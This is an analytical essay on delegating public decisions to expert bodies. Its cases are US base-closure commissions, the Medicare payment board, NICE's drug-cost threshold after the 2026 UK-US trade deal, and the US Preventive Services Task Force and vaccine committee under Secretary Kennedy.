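General inflation explains only a small part of the extra cost. Most of it came from construction. GAO found that the Pentagon kept identifying a need for new and renovated buildings. Construction for all four earlier rounds had cost less than $7 billion in total. By 2012 GAO expected 75 of the 182 approved recommendations to cost more than they saved over 20 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

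A Pentagon official, Lucian Niemeyer, later acknowledged that the department had deliberately used the round to renew its buildings, and that the law had limited Congress's ability to oversee the cost. To stop one another from rescuing bases, legislators had given up the power to strike out single items, which was also their usual means of stopping a wasteful project. The Pentagon could reply that the round's main purpose was to reorganize the armed forces rather than to save money, but GAO's *Military Bases* (2018) found that the department had generally not measured whether it achieved that purpose.

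By 2020 the Pentagon had spent $64.5 billion on all five rounds, about 50% more than the $43 billion the commissions had forecast. It claims that the closures save $12 billion a year, but a 2022 GAO audit found that the department lacked complete records of how it had calculated that figure. The earlier rounds very probably saved money, but nobody can say confidently how much.

### Keeping the courts out

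The 1991 list included the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and others sued to save it, alleging that the Pentagon and the commission had broken the Act's procedural rules. An appeals court ruled that judges could hear some of these claims. Specter argued the case himself before the Supreme Court and lost.

In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), all nine justices agreed that the plaintiffs could not use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for court review of federal agencies. That law covers only an agency's final action. The secretary's and commission's reports were not final because no base could close until the president approved the list, and the president is not an agency. Five justices added that the 1990 Act left the president's choice to his discretion, so courts could not review it even if the advice he received was defective.

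Justice Souter, writing for the other four justices, would have relied on the design of the Act. He called the all-or-nothing rule its "linchpin". A court that removed one base from the list would do what the Act forbade both the president and Congress to do, and other towns would want the same. The commission also disbanded after each round, so it might not exist when a court wanted it to reconsider. Souter's concurrence in *Dalton* is more persuasive on base closures because it explains why judicial review would wreck this particular scheme. The majority's reasoning applies beyond base closures, since a president's approval can shield the experts' procedural mistakes from an ordinary lawsuit wherever he takes the final step.

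### Congress refuses new rounds

The Pentagon asked for another round of base closures in every budget request from 2013 to 2018. Congress refused each time, and the Pentagon has not asked since. In 2017 it estimated that about a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but GAO judged the analysis too inaccurate to give Congress a reasonable estimate. For years Congress also used its defence bills to ban spending money even on planning a round. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Base Instincts* (2025) still argues for one.

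Congress has offered one substitute, a 2018 law that lets a state's governor propose a base for closure if the local governments concerned support it. No state had applied by April 2019, which is unsurprising because the scheme depends on the people who would lose most from a closure.

Without a commission, legislators have gone back to defending individual sites. Military Times' *Draft defense bill would halt cuts, closures of military health facilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House subcommittee proposed to block changes at 41 military hospitals and clinics and restore the staff and services they had in March. The members had a valid complaint, because the Pentagon had not given Congress the information it wanted about its plans. A base-closure round would have required hearings and published data.

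### The veterans' facilities commission

In 2018 Congress copied the base-closure model for Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, many of which were old or half empty. A nine-member Asset and Infrastructure Review Commission was to review the department's proposals and send a list to the president. The Senate had to confirm the members.

The department published its proposals in March 2022, before the Senate had confirmed any of the commission's nominees. They included closing or rebuilding 35 medical centres in 21 states, according to the American Legion's *Senators announce they will block AIR Commission*. Jon Tester of Montana chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the nominations. He immediately called any reduction in services for Montana's veterans "a non-starter" in the committee's *Tester Statement on Republican-Backed Bill that Led to Commission*.

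On 27 June, seven Democratic and five Republican senators, including Tester, announced that they opposed letting the process go forward. Sen. John Thune, who had fought to save Ellsworth in 2005, correctly described this as the end of the commission in *Thune, Rounds, Colleagues Announce End of VA AIR Commission* (2022). According to Marine Corps Times (2022), the senators said the department could modernize its hospitals without a commission. Mike Bost, the senior Republican on the House veterans' committee, accused them of refusing a duty the law had given them.

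Stopping a base-closure list took two-thirds of both houses, but twelve senators stopped this commission by leaving its nine posts empty. Without commissioners, the statutory deadlines passed and nothing happened. The base commissions had the same weakness. In 2005 Senator Trent Lott of Mississippi, a state with several bases, held up the nomination of the commission's chairman. President George W. Bush bypassed him by appointing all nine members while the Senate was in recess, about six weeks before the Pentagon published its list.

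### The Medicare board

The 2010 Affordable Care Act was written to guard against this danger. It created an Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow the growth of Medicare spending. The president was to appoint its 15 members for staggered six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation (KFF, 2011). The word "Advisory" was misleading, because the board's proposals would have taken effect unless Congress stopped them. If there were no board, the health secretary's proposals would have had the same force.

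A forecast determined whether the board had to propose savings. From 2013, Medicare's chief actuary had to compare forecast growth in spending per patient, averaged over five years, with a target. The target was at first the average of general inflation and medical inflation, and from 2018 it was to be economic growth per head plus one percentage point. If forecast growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings equal to the excess, up to a maximum that rose from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of Medicare spending. For example, if Medicare was due to spend $600 billion and forecast growth was 4.8 per cent against a target of 4 per cent, the board would have had to propose savings of 0.8 per cent, or $4.8 billion. If the excess had been three points, the 1.5 per cent maximum would have limited the cut to $9 billion.

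The Act also told the board what it could not do. It could not ration care, raise taxes or premiums, increase what patients paid for treatment, cut benefits or change who qualified. Hospitals, which had already accepted other cuts, were exempt for the first few years. Most of the savings would therefore have had to come from payments to doctors, private Medicare insurers and drug plans. (Britain's limits on spending on medicines work differently, by deciding which treatments are worth their price.)

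The board had until 15 January of the following year to send Congress its proposal. If it missed the deadline, the health secretary had to write one. Congress could replace the proposal with another that saved as much. To pass one that saved less, it had to waive the savings requirement, which needed the votes of three-fifths of the Senate. If Congress had enacted no substitute by 15 August, the secretary had to carry out the original proposal, and no court could review how she carried it out.

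The Medicare law constrained Congress more tightly than the base-closure law did. Congress could keep every base open if it had enough votes to reject the list. Members who disliked a Medicare proposal had to find the same savings elsewhere, so they could choose who bore the cut but could not easily avoid making one.

### Why nobody ever used it

The cuts were never triggered. Medicare spending per patient grew unusually slowly after 2010, and in the first finding, in 2013, the actuary projected growth of about 1 per cent a year against a target of about 3 per cent. In later forecasts, the expected date of the first cuts kept moving back. By 2017 the first trigger was expected in 2021, with savings to follow in 2023, according to KFF's *FAQs*.

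Neither President Obama nor President Trump nominated anyone to the board. It had nothing to do, and each nomination would have reopened the dispute over the whole health law. The posts were also hard to fill, because members had to give up other employment. Supporters of the cuts had little to lose by leaving the board empty, since the secretary would act in its place. If the trigger had been met, one presidential appointee would have exercised the power that Congress had justified by the expertise and independence of 15 people.

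By June 2017, before the trigger had been met, the board had already faced court challenges and at least six bills to abolish it, according to Alston & Bird (2017). One lawsuit failed because the board had not yet harmed anybody. The Act also allowed Congress to abolish the board by a special resolution, but only between January and August 2017 and only with the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Congress let that period lapse, then repealed the board by an ordinary law in February 2018. The House passed that law by 240 votes to 186, short of the three-fifths that the resolution would have required. The higher threshold gave the board no lasting protection, because one Congress cannot stop a later one from repealing its laws.

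The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, had predicted that abolishing the board would add about $17.5 billion to deficits over ten years. Congress abolished the board before it had sent Congress any proposals.

### Unaccountable rationing

Opponents charged that unelected officials would ration care for older people. The Act forbade rationing but did not define it, and critics argued that the board could cause it by cutting fees. If Medicare paid doctors much less than private insurers did, more doctors would turn Medicare patients away. Those patients would find it harder to see a doctor, even though Medicare still covered the same services.

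Others objected to the transfer of power itself. Mary Grealy, who spoke for a group of large health companies with money at stake, complained to a House committee that the board did not respect elected members' right to set Medicare policy. Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, also warned that the secretary kept the board's powers even while it had no members.

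Defenders answered that Congress had written the target, limited the cuts and protected patients' benefits. Legislators could substitute their own savings whenever they liked. Doctors might leave if fees fell too far, whoever cut them. The defenders' best evidence was Congress's record. A 1997 law set a formula for limiting doctors' fees, but Congress postponed the required cuts every year from 2003 until it abolished the formula in 2015. Congress already had an expert commission to advise it on Medicare payments, and could ignore the advice whenever doctors, hospitals or insurers objected.

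That record is fairly convincing evidence that advice alone was not controlling fees. The defenders were also right that the board could not have denied a patient treatment. Their answer on accountability was weaker. A voter who thought Medicare should spend more could not easily get that through Congress, because the Act had made "no cut" the one option that needed a supermajority.

### Why their fates differed

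The base commissions were temporary, so members of Congress could approve one round of closures, see what it did and decide whether to allow another. The Medicare board was permanent and could have demanded cuts every year. Yet the veterans' commission was also temporary, and it never met. Because a temporary power expires unless Congress renews it, Congress has been able to prevent new rounds of base closures since 2005 by declining to act.

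Where the losers are matters more. Closing a list of bases harms a minority of districts, and the others share the savings. Medicare has patients and doctors in every district, and the industries facing cuts had national lobbies, so no large group of legislators could support the board without angering someone at home. But this does not explain the veterans' commission either. Its losers were as local as those of the base closures, so a majority of unaffected members should have been available to support it too.

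The veterans' commission differed from the base commissions mainly in timing. Senators learned what their states stood to lose before they had to approve the veterans' commissioners, while in 2005 the base commissioners were in office before the Pentagon published its list. The Medicare board fits this explanation reasonably well. It had issued no list, but the Act exempted hospitals and protected patients, so doctors, insurers and drug companies could tell that the first cuts would fall on them.

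Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the Medicare board was also part of a law that no Republican had voted for. The early base-closure rounds were also helped by the end of the Cold War, when the armed forces were shrinking and some bases plainly had to go. An undecided list of closures is not enough to win Congress's consent. Congress refused the Pentagon's requests for a new round between 2013 and 2018, when nobody knew which bases it would close. But members remembered the cost of the 2005 round, and many could guess which bases in their own states were at risk.

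## NICE and the duty to fund the drugs it recommends

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), founded in 1999, openly judges whether treatments, including new drugs, are worth their price to England's National Health Service (NHS), which pays for most care out of taxes. When NICE recommends a drug, the NHS has to fund it, and ministers cannot change the recommendation. For most of its history NICE also chose how much the NHS should pay for a given gain in health. In March 2026 ministers took the power to make that choice themselves, to carry out a trade deal with the United States.

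### Which guidance binds

The NHS in England must by law fund any treatment that NICE recommends in a technology appraisal, normally within three months of final guidance, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025). An appraisal assesses one product, usually a new drug, for a defined group of patients. The duty also covers a separate programme for drugs for very rare diseases. A refusal has less legal force, since local health bodies may still pay for a drug that NICE has turned down, though they seldom do.

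The government imposed the duty in 2002, after years of complaints that access to a drug depended on where patients lived. Having NICE decide also spared ministers from defending each refusal.

NICE's ordinary guidelines, which cover the whole treatment of a condition, are not binding. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* says only that the NHS should take full account of them. NICE's *Faster alignment of technology appraisals with clinical guidelines* gives an example from type 2 diabetes. The funding duty still applied to recommended drugs under patent, but NICE chose to withdraw its appraisals of dapagliflozin, which had lost its patent, and rely on the guideline instead.

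Dapagliflozin is now cheap enough that doctors will probably keep prescribing it. But the funding duty gives expensive new products a legal claim on the budget, which older drugs, nurses and physiotherapists don't have. A manager who has to save money must take it from services that are not compulsory.

### The price of a year of health

To compare a cancer drug with a treatment for arthritis, NICE needs a common measure of benefit. It uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which multiplies the length of life by its quality. A year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year at half that quality as 0.5. The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra QALYs it brings, both compared with existing care. For an imaginary drug the calculation might look like this:

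| | Years of life | Quality | QALYs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing care | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | £10,000 |
| New drug | 4 | 0.65 | 2.6 | £50,000 |
| Difference | | | 1.4 | £40,000 |

Dividing £40,000 by 1.4 gives about £28,600 per QALY. (The example ignores the lower weight NICE gives to later costs and benefits.) Until April 2026 NICE's committees usually accepted drugs that cost less than £20,000 per QALY and seldom accepted those above £30,000. For drugs in between, like this one, they considered how reliable the evidence was and whether the calculation had left out some benefit.

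The threshold also limits the price a company can charge. At £30,000 per QALY, the company could charge up to £42,000 more than existing care costs for the drug's 1.4 additional QALYs. At £35,000, it could charge up to £49,000 more. A higher threshold therefore lets in a few drugs that would have failed and raises what the NHS may pay for drugs that would have passed anyway.

NICE makes exceptions to its usual cost-effectiveness threshold. It gives extra weight to quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained by severely ill patients, and it applies a threshold range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY to treatments for ultra-rare diseases.

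The quality scores come from surveys in which members of the public judge how bad different states of health would be. In 2026 NICE replaced its questionnaire, which graded problems such as pain and anxiety on three levels, with one that has five levels and a new set of scores. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on behalf of the drug industry's trade association that some medicines could become harder to obtain, particularly those that improve life without prolonging it. Whoever controls the scores can evidently change which drugs pass without changing the threshold.

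### From the evidence to the courts

Ministers tell NICE which technologies to appraise. The manufacturer submits its trial results and an economic model, which projects costs and quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) over the patients' lives. Outside academics check the model. An independent committee that includes doctors, economists and lay members studies the evidence and hears from patients and specialists. If the committee is inclined not to recommend the technology, NICE publishes a draft for comment, and the manufacturer often offers a lower price.

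Companies, patient groups and professional bodies can appeal against the final draft, but only by arguing that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached a conclusion that the evidence cannot reasonably support. An appeal panel can send the case back to the committee but cannot itself approve the drug. After that, the only recourse is judicial review.

The leading case concerned donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In 2006 NICE restricted it to patients with moderate disease because it judged the drug too expensive for its benefit in mild cases. Eisai, which sold the drug, asked for the economic model behind that finding. NICE supplied a version that Eisai could read but not run, so the company couldn't test how changing an assumption affected the result. In *Eisai v NICE* (2008), the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to provide a fully working copy.

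The judges took no view on whether the drug was worth its price. NICE released the model, considered the comments and kept the restriction. It did not recommend the drug for mild disease until 2011, after a new appraisal. In *Dalton v. Specter*, the US Supreme Court refused to review procedural complaints about the base-closure commission's work, whereas the English court enforced a fair procedure and left the decision with the experts. The English approach slows NICE somewhat, but it makes errors in a model much easier to find.

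### What the money would otherwise have bought

Money the NHS spends on a drug is not available for other care. A cost-effectiveness threshold makes sense only if the drugs that pass it produce at least as much health as the care they displace.

Karl Claxton and colleagues tried to measure that displaced care in *Methods for the Estimation of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence Cost-Effectiveness Threshold* (2015). They compared what England's local health bodies spent on different groups of diseases, estimated how much extra spending reduced deaths, and converted the result into QALYs. They concluded that the NHS gained or lost one QALY for every £12,936 added to or cut from its budget. If that is right, spending £10 million on a drug at £30,000 per QALY gains about 333 QALYs but displaces care that would have produced about 773.

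Later estimates, also from the University of York, put the figure between £5,000 and £15,000, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*. In *The Lancet* in 2024, Huseyin Naci and colleagues calculated that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had produced about 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion. Using the top of the York range, they calculated that the same money spent on other NHS care would have produced 5 million.

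The Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation founded by the drug industry's trade association, objected early on that the York team could observe deaths but had to assume much of the effect on quality of life. This is a fair criticism of a figure as exact as £12,936, but the true figure would have to be more than twice as high for drugs at £30,000 per QALY to add as much health as they displace.

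The industry also repays the NHS part of its sales of branded medicines under a national agreement, and most drugs become much cheaper once their patents expire. Drugs therefore cost the NHS less over time than the estimates in an appraisal. Many people would also accept a smaller total gain in health if more of it went to the dying.

Another reply is that drugs do not displace anything when the government finds new money for them. Ed Wilson, a health economist at Exeter, told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the objection still holds because the new money could also go to better uses, such as shortening waiting lists. He is right as long as the health service has other worthwhile things to buy. The political problem is harder to answer. A patient refused a cancer drug knows it and can appear on television, but nobody can identify the people who waited longer for an operation because the drug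 was funded.

### Getting round NICE

That imbalance helps explain the Cancer Drugs Fund. David Cameron promised it before the 2010 election, and from 2011 it gave England £200 million a year for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Ministers let NICE's verdicts stand and paid for the drugs from a separate budget. The fund's annual spending had reached £416 million by 2014–15. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues (2017) examined the 47 uses of drugs that the fund covered in early 2015 and found evidence of longer survival for only 18, with a median gain of about three months.

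In 2016 the government gave NICE the power to decide which drugs enter the fund. The fund now pays for promising drugs for a limited time while doctors collect more evidence, and NICE then decides whether funding should continue. The change restored NICE's authority, though withdrawing a drug that patients already take is presumably harder than refusing it at the start.

The health service wanted protection from NICE's approvals as well. A drug can be worth its price for each patient but unaffordable for all of them at once. Sofosbuvir, which cures hepatitis C, had a list price of about £35,000 for a standard course, and roughly 160,000 people in England had the disease. Treating them all at that price would have cost about £5.6 billion.

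From April 2017 NICE therefore applied a budget impact test. If a drug was likely to cost more than £20 million in any of its first three years, NHS England, which runs the health service, could negotiate a lower price with the company. If they failed to agree, NHS England could ask NICE to postpone the funding duty. Pink Sheet's *NICE Appraisal Changes* reported criticism that patients might wait up to three years for drugs that NICE had found cost-effective. Being able to delay also restored bargaining power that the NHS had lost because it had to fund recommended drugs within three months.

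### The trade deal and the new power

Neither of these changes altered the threshold. The pressure to raise it came from outside the health service. In 2025 drug companies threatened to withdraw investment from Britain, and President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported medicines. On 1 December the British and American governments announced a deal under which Britain's drug exports would enter the United States tariff-free for at least three years. In return, Britain would spend about 25 per cent more on new medicines, reduce the industry's repayments and raise NICE's threshold range to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY.

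The health secretary had no legal power to order the last of these. NICE (2025) said the same day that it would apply the new range as soon as new regulations allowed. Eight days later the government opened a consultation on giving ministers the power to set the threshold and exempting NICE from consulting on the resulting changes to its methods.

The Department of Health and Social Care acknowledges in *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) that most of the 203 respondents disliked the plan. Three-quarters opposed removing the duty to consult, and many warned of political interference. The department also asked whether the power should be limited to the threshold, and 57 per cent said no, but for opposing reasons. Many of them wanted ministers to have no such power, while some companies wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The government went ahead, but it confined the power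 to the appraisals that bind the NHS and dropped its plan to cover other guidance.

Ministers signed the regulations on 2 March 2026, and they came into force on 24 March. Like a base-closure list, they took effect unless legislators stopped them. UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) records two official complaints. A Lords committee found that the government had not explained its aims and plans well enough. Three weeks after the regulations became law, a joint committee of both Houses reported that they made "unusual or unexpected use" of the power ministers had used to issue them. That criticism is rare. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments' *Scrutinising Statutory Instruments* gives four instances in a session in which the committee examined 1,324 instruments. Members of both Houses tabled motions to annul the regulations,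 but the motions lapsed when the session ended on 29 April.

The first direction came almost at once. On 2 April NICE announced that its committees would use the new range immediately. For drugs that had only just failed under the old range, NICE had planned to add £5,000 to the highest ratio the committee had been willing to accept, without further discussion. The new range does not apply to the programme for very rare diseases, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026). In July the health department published goals, agreed with NICE, for how NICE's work should support economic growth. These goals draw NICE towards the same industrial aims, though they are not a direction.

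### Benefits and costs so far

NICE already recommended 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluated, and it expects the higher threshold range to add only three to five a year. Enhertu, a breast cancer drug that NICE had earlier rejected as too expensive, won approval in September 2026, and about 1,000 women a year in England can now receive it (Arab News, *AstraZeneca-Daiichi breast cancer drug cleared for NHS use in England*). One of its makers credited a change in how NICE values drugs for late-stage cancer, but the companies have kept their terms secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the higher threshold contributed. The industry's trade association estimates that the higher range could benefit 15,000 patients a year (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*).

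Estimates of the cost vary widely because they cover different periods and different parts of the deal. The government estimates that the whole deal will cost about £1 billion within the current budget period. Claxton told The Pharmaceutical Journal that the higher threshold alone would eventually cost the NHS about £5 billion, not counting the lower repayments.

In July 2026 researchers from York, Liverpool and New Zealand projected in the *British Medical Journal* that the deal would divert £44.7 billion from other health services by 2036 and cause 229,000 excess deaths, according to Common Dreams' *US-UK Medicine Deal Will Take 'Wrecking Ball' to NHS*. The death estimate assumes that ministers find no extra money, and it depends on how many lives other NHS spending saves, which economists were already disputing. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, had defended the deal in April as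 a source of "life-changing new medicines" for patients who would otherwise have gone without.

The government could narrow the dispute by publishing its own long-term estimate, but it has refused, citing international relations and commercial interests. The chairs of six parliamentary committees wrote to the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, in September (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). The auditor has begun preliminary inquiries, according to UA.News' *UK National Audit Office to examine US drug deal*.

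### Who should set the threshold

Ministers argue that the threshold expresses how much public money should go on new medicines, and that elected politicians should decide this. NICE could not properly weigh exports or investment, because its legal duties concern health and social care. The history of the threshold supports their argument. NICE had no explicit threshold when it began, and the range it adopted in 2004 reflected what its committees had been accepting. The range then stayed the same for two decades while general prices rose by about three-quarters. NICE's chief executive, Samantha Roberts, agreed that government should decide the level of health spending.

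The new division of labour resembles the Bank of England's, with ministers setting the target and experts pursuing it. The law still forbids ministers to tell NICE what to recommend about a particular drug. Even OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, which broadly welcomes ministerial control, criticises the lack of a transparent process for giving ministers evidence before they change the threshold, and asks whether any evidence lay behind the £25,000 to £35,000 range.

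Critics think ministers' power over the threshold gives foreign governments and drug companies an opening to influence it. Baroness Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords that the new range had been agreed "as part of the landmark pharmaceuticals trade deal" (*Prescription Drugs*, Merron 2026). The two governments had therefore agreed the range before the consultation opened and before ministers had the power to impose it. When only NICE's board could change the threshold, a British negotiator could truthfully say that the government did not control it. In May, *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare* (Dearden 2026) announced that campaigners were taking the government to court.

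The democratic argument is sound, but it supports a more open decision than this one. Voters can hold ministers responsible for a threshold only if they know roughly what it costs and who loses from it. Ministers can also lower the threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care conceded that this might make Britain less predictable for companies, although it expects changes to be very rare. The guarantee of tariff-free exports lasts only three years, so American negotiators may soon have another chance to ask for a higher threshold.

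## American health panels whose recommendations bind insurers

British ministers gained influence over NICE's decisions by taking control of its threshold, whereas the U.S. health secretary has gained influence over two comparable panels by replacing their members. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force grades services such as cancer screening, and the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which also created the Medicare board, first gave the two panels power over private insurers by requiring most insurers to pay for what the panels recommend.

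### How the Act turned advice into a duty

The Task Force has 16 unpaid members, mostly doctors and researchers, who serve staggered four-year terms. They review the evidence on a service, publish a draft for comment and vote on a grade. An A means high certainty of substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of moderate net benefit. Most insurers must cover services with either grade at no charge to the patient. More than 40 services qualify, including lung cancer screening, statins and nicotine patches. Insurers may decide for themselves whether to cover other services. The grades reflect benefit, not price, so the Task Force has no equivalent of NICE's threshold to push prices down.

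The Act also requires the health secretary to set an interval of at least a year between a recommendation and the duty to cover the service. When the interval ends, the duty begins without any further decision, so the Task Force's grades have default force.

The vaccine committee has less formal power than the Task Force. It advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and its votes do not bind private insurers until the CDC's director adopts them. A Task Force grade, by contrast, takes effect if the secretary does nothing. The committee's recommendations also help determine which vaccines veterans and people on low incomes receive through government programmes.

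### The challenge to the Task Force

Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness company with about 70 employees, wanted to leave certain drugs out of its health plan and to charge for other services. In 2020 it sued, along with other small businesses and individuals. Their main argument concerned how the Task Force's members were appointed.

The Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's principal officers. The head of a department may appoint inferior officers, whose work a superior directs and supervises. When the Task Force only gave advice, its members were neither kind of officer. Congress made them officers by giving their grades legal force, and the plaintiffs argued that nobody supervised them. If so, the members needed Senate confirmation, which none had, and insurers' duty to cover services they had graded since 2010 was open to challenge.

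The 2010 Act seemed to support the plaintiffs, because it required the members and their recommendations to be "independent and, to the extent practicable, not subject to political pressure". A federal appeals court agreed that a panel could not be independent in this way and also answer to a political appointee.

To save the mandate, the government had to show that the panel was less independent than it looked. The Biden administration made that argument, and the Trump administration continued to make it. The American Public Health Association also asked the Supreme Court to rule for the secretary, and the Court did so by six votes to three on 27 June 2025 in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc* (2025).

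Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two of the secretary's powers. The secretary appoints the members and can dismiss them at will because no statute protects them. He can also block a recommendation before it binds insurers. Kavanaugh explained that the secretary can combine these powers by asking the panel to withdraw a grade, dismissing the members who refuse, and putting the same request to their replacements. The secretary can also declare that a grade is not in effect, or issue a regulation requiring his approval before any grade takes effect. Kavanaugh read "independent" to mean mainly that members must not act for the universities, hospitals and professional associations they come from.

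Justice Thomas, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the majority had derived the secretary's power to appoint the panel's members from two unclear laws passed decades apart. He argued that without a clear statute, the members needed Senate confirmation. Confirmation would have slowed appointments but given the Senate a say in who sat on the panel.

### What the ruling gave the secretary

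The decision kept recommended screening free for insured patients by confirming that the health secretary, a political appointee, controls the Task Force that chooses the screening. Until then, officials had generally treated the Task Force as independent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court’s Appointments Clause Ruling Preserves ACA Preventive-Services Coverage Requirements* (2025) found no public report of a secretary removing a member. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, earlier secretaries had formal authority but left real authority to the panel. The secretary can override the Task Force without a vote, whereas overriding a base-closure list took two-thirds of both houses of Congress.

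The majority argued that the arrangement preserves expertise and accountability, because experts decide first and a politician takes responsibility for the final decision. This fairly describes a secretary who openly blocks a grade, but not one who replaces members until the panel agrees with him, because the decision then appears under the experts' name. The secretary may be unable to order the panel to award an A or a B, but Kavanaugh noted that he could sometimes get one by replacing the members who refused.

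The Task Force had last met in March 2025. Its next meeting was due on 10 July, less than two weeks after the ruling, but the department postponed it and later cancelled others. The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed the panel's leaders in May 2026 and appointed eight members that September. Insurers must still cover services that already have an A or B grade, but new evidence cannot change the list until the panel votes.

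### Replacing the vaccine advisers

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines for years before President Trump chose him as health secretary. On 9 June 2025, 18 days before the *Braidwood* ruling, he dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee. He cited conflicts of interest and said the committee had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines. His department added that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028.

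The evidence for the first reason was weak. In *JAMA* in 2025, Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported that the share of committee members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 per cent in 2000 to about 5 per cent in 2024. The second reason was more candid. Staggered terms prevent a new administration from replacing a whole panel quickly, but not if the secretary can dismiss everyone at once.

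Kennedy named the first new members two days later. That year the new committee voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination. In December it voted 8–3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination up to individual parents when the mother had tested negative for the virus. The CDC adopted all three changes.

On 5 January 2026 the CDC went further and cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11. Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries, and the CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, based the new schedule partly on talks with officials from Denmark, Germany and Japan. He did not consult the vaccine committee, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

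### The medical groups' lawsuit

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued Kennedy in July 2025, and they widened the case as he made further changes. They accused the department of circumventing its long-standing, evidence-based procedures for setting vaccine policy, according to the academy's *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, granted much of what they wanted while the case continues, suspending the January schedule, the committee's three votes and the appointments of 13 of its 15 members.

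Murphy held that O'Neill had no authority to change the childhood schedule without the committee. Congress had named the committee in its laws on private insurance, Medicaid and veterans' care, so the CDC at least had to consider its advice. He also faulted the government for giving no adequate reason for abandoning its usual practice. The government argued that the secretary's general power to advise the states on public health gave him enough authority for the change, and that courts could not review how he used that power. When Murphy asked whether a court could review official advice to have lunch with someone who had measles, the government's lawyer said it could not.

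Murphy assessed the appointments under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires an advisory committee to have a fair balance of viewpoints for the work it does. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, counting the two newest, whom he assumed to be qualified. Choosing members had usually involved a wide search and taken about two years, but Kennedy's department found the first group in less than four months.

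Murphy found that nine members lacked the necessary expertise, but he also suspended four others because he thought a faulty process had tainted the whole committee. He left only the two newest members in place because they had joined after the medical groups asked for the order. The committee cannot vote with only two members.

The 1972 Act covers only bodies that advise. When Murphy asked whether the Act still covered the vaccine committee after *Braidwood*, the medical groups had to argue that the committee remained mainly advisory, since its votes have no effect until the CDC's director adopts them. Congress has expressly exempted the Task Force from the Act, so the Task Force has less protection than the committee against a secretary who fills it with people of one view, even though its advice has more legal force.

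### The appeal

The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, and accepted for now the suspension of the votes and the January schedule. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, argued for the government that appointing an adviser has no legal consequences by itself. They cited *Dalton v. Specter*, where the base-closure commission's report had no legal consequences until the president approved it. They also objected that Murphy had judged each member's credentials himself. In their view, he could have suspended only as many appointments as needed to restore balance, or left the members in place and blocked the CDC from adopting their recommendations.

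Three appeal judges heard the case on 6 October 2026. The Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that the chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained his legal authority for suspending the appointments. *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*, by Robert Malone, one of the suspended members, and Glasspool Malone, describes the hearing in more detail. Barron pointed out that the statute Murphy used lets a court postpone an action, but these appointments had already taken effect. Another judge asked whether the medical groups would suffer any harm if the committee voted exactly as they wished. Their lawyer, Andrew Pincus, said they would, because the committee would still be unbalanced.

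Malone has a stake in the outcome, but his account fits the independent report of Barron's doubts. The suspension of the appointments looks vulnerable, though the judges seem to have questioned Murphy's remedy more than they defended Kennedy's choices. The court had not ruled by 10 November, according to *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about who is keeping the committee empty. The government says any new appointments would end up back in court. Experts quoted in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* say nothing prevents Kennedy from appointing members by the proper procedure. The department did not ask for new nominations until late October, more than seven months after Murphy's ruling, so the delay is at least partly its own choice.

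### What happens when nobody can vote

The committee has not met since December 2025. Its older recommendations still bind insurers, but it cannot add or withdraw any. In June 2026 Trump ordered the CDC and the committee to update the childhood schedule, but the committee has too few members to do so. An empty committee is therefore safer for the medical groups than the one Kennedy chose, at least for vaccines already on the list.

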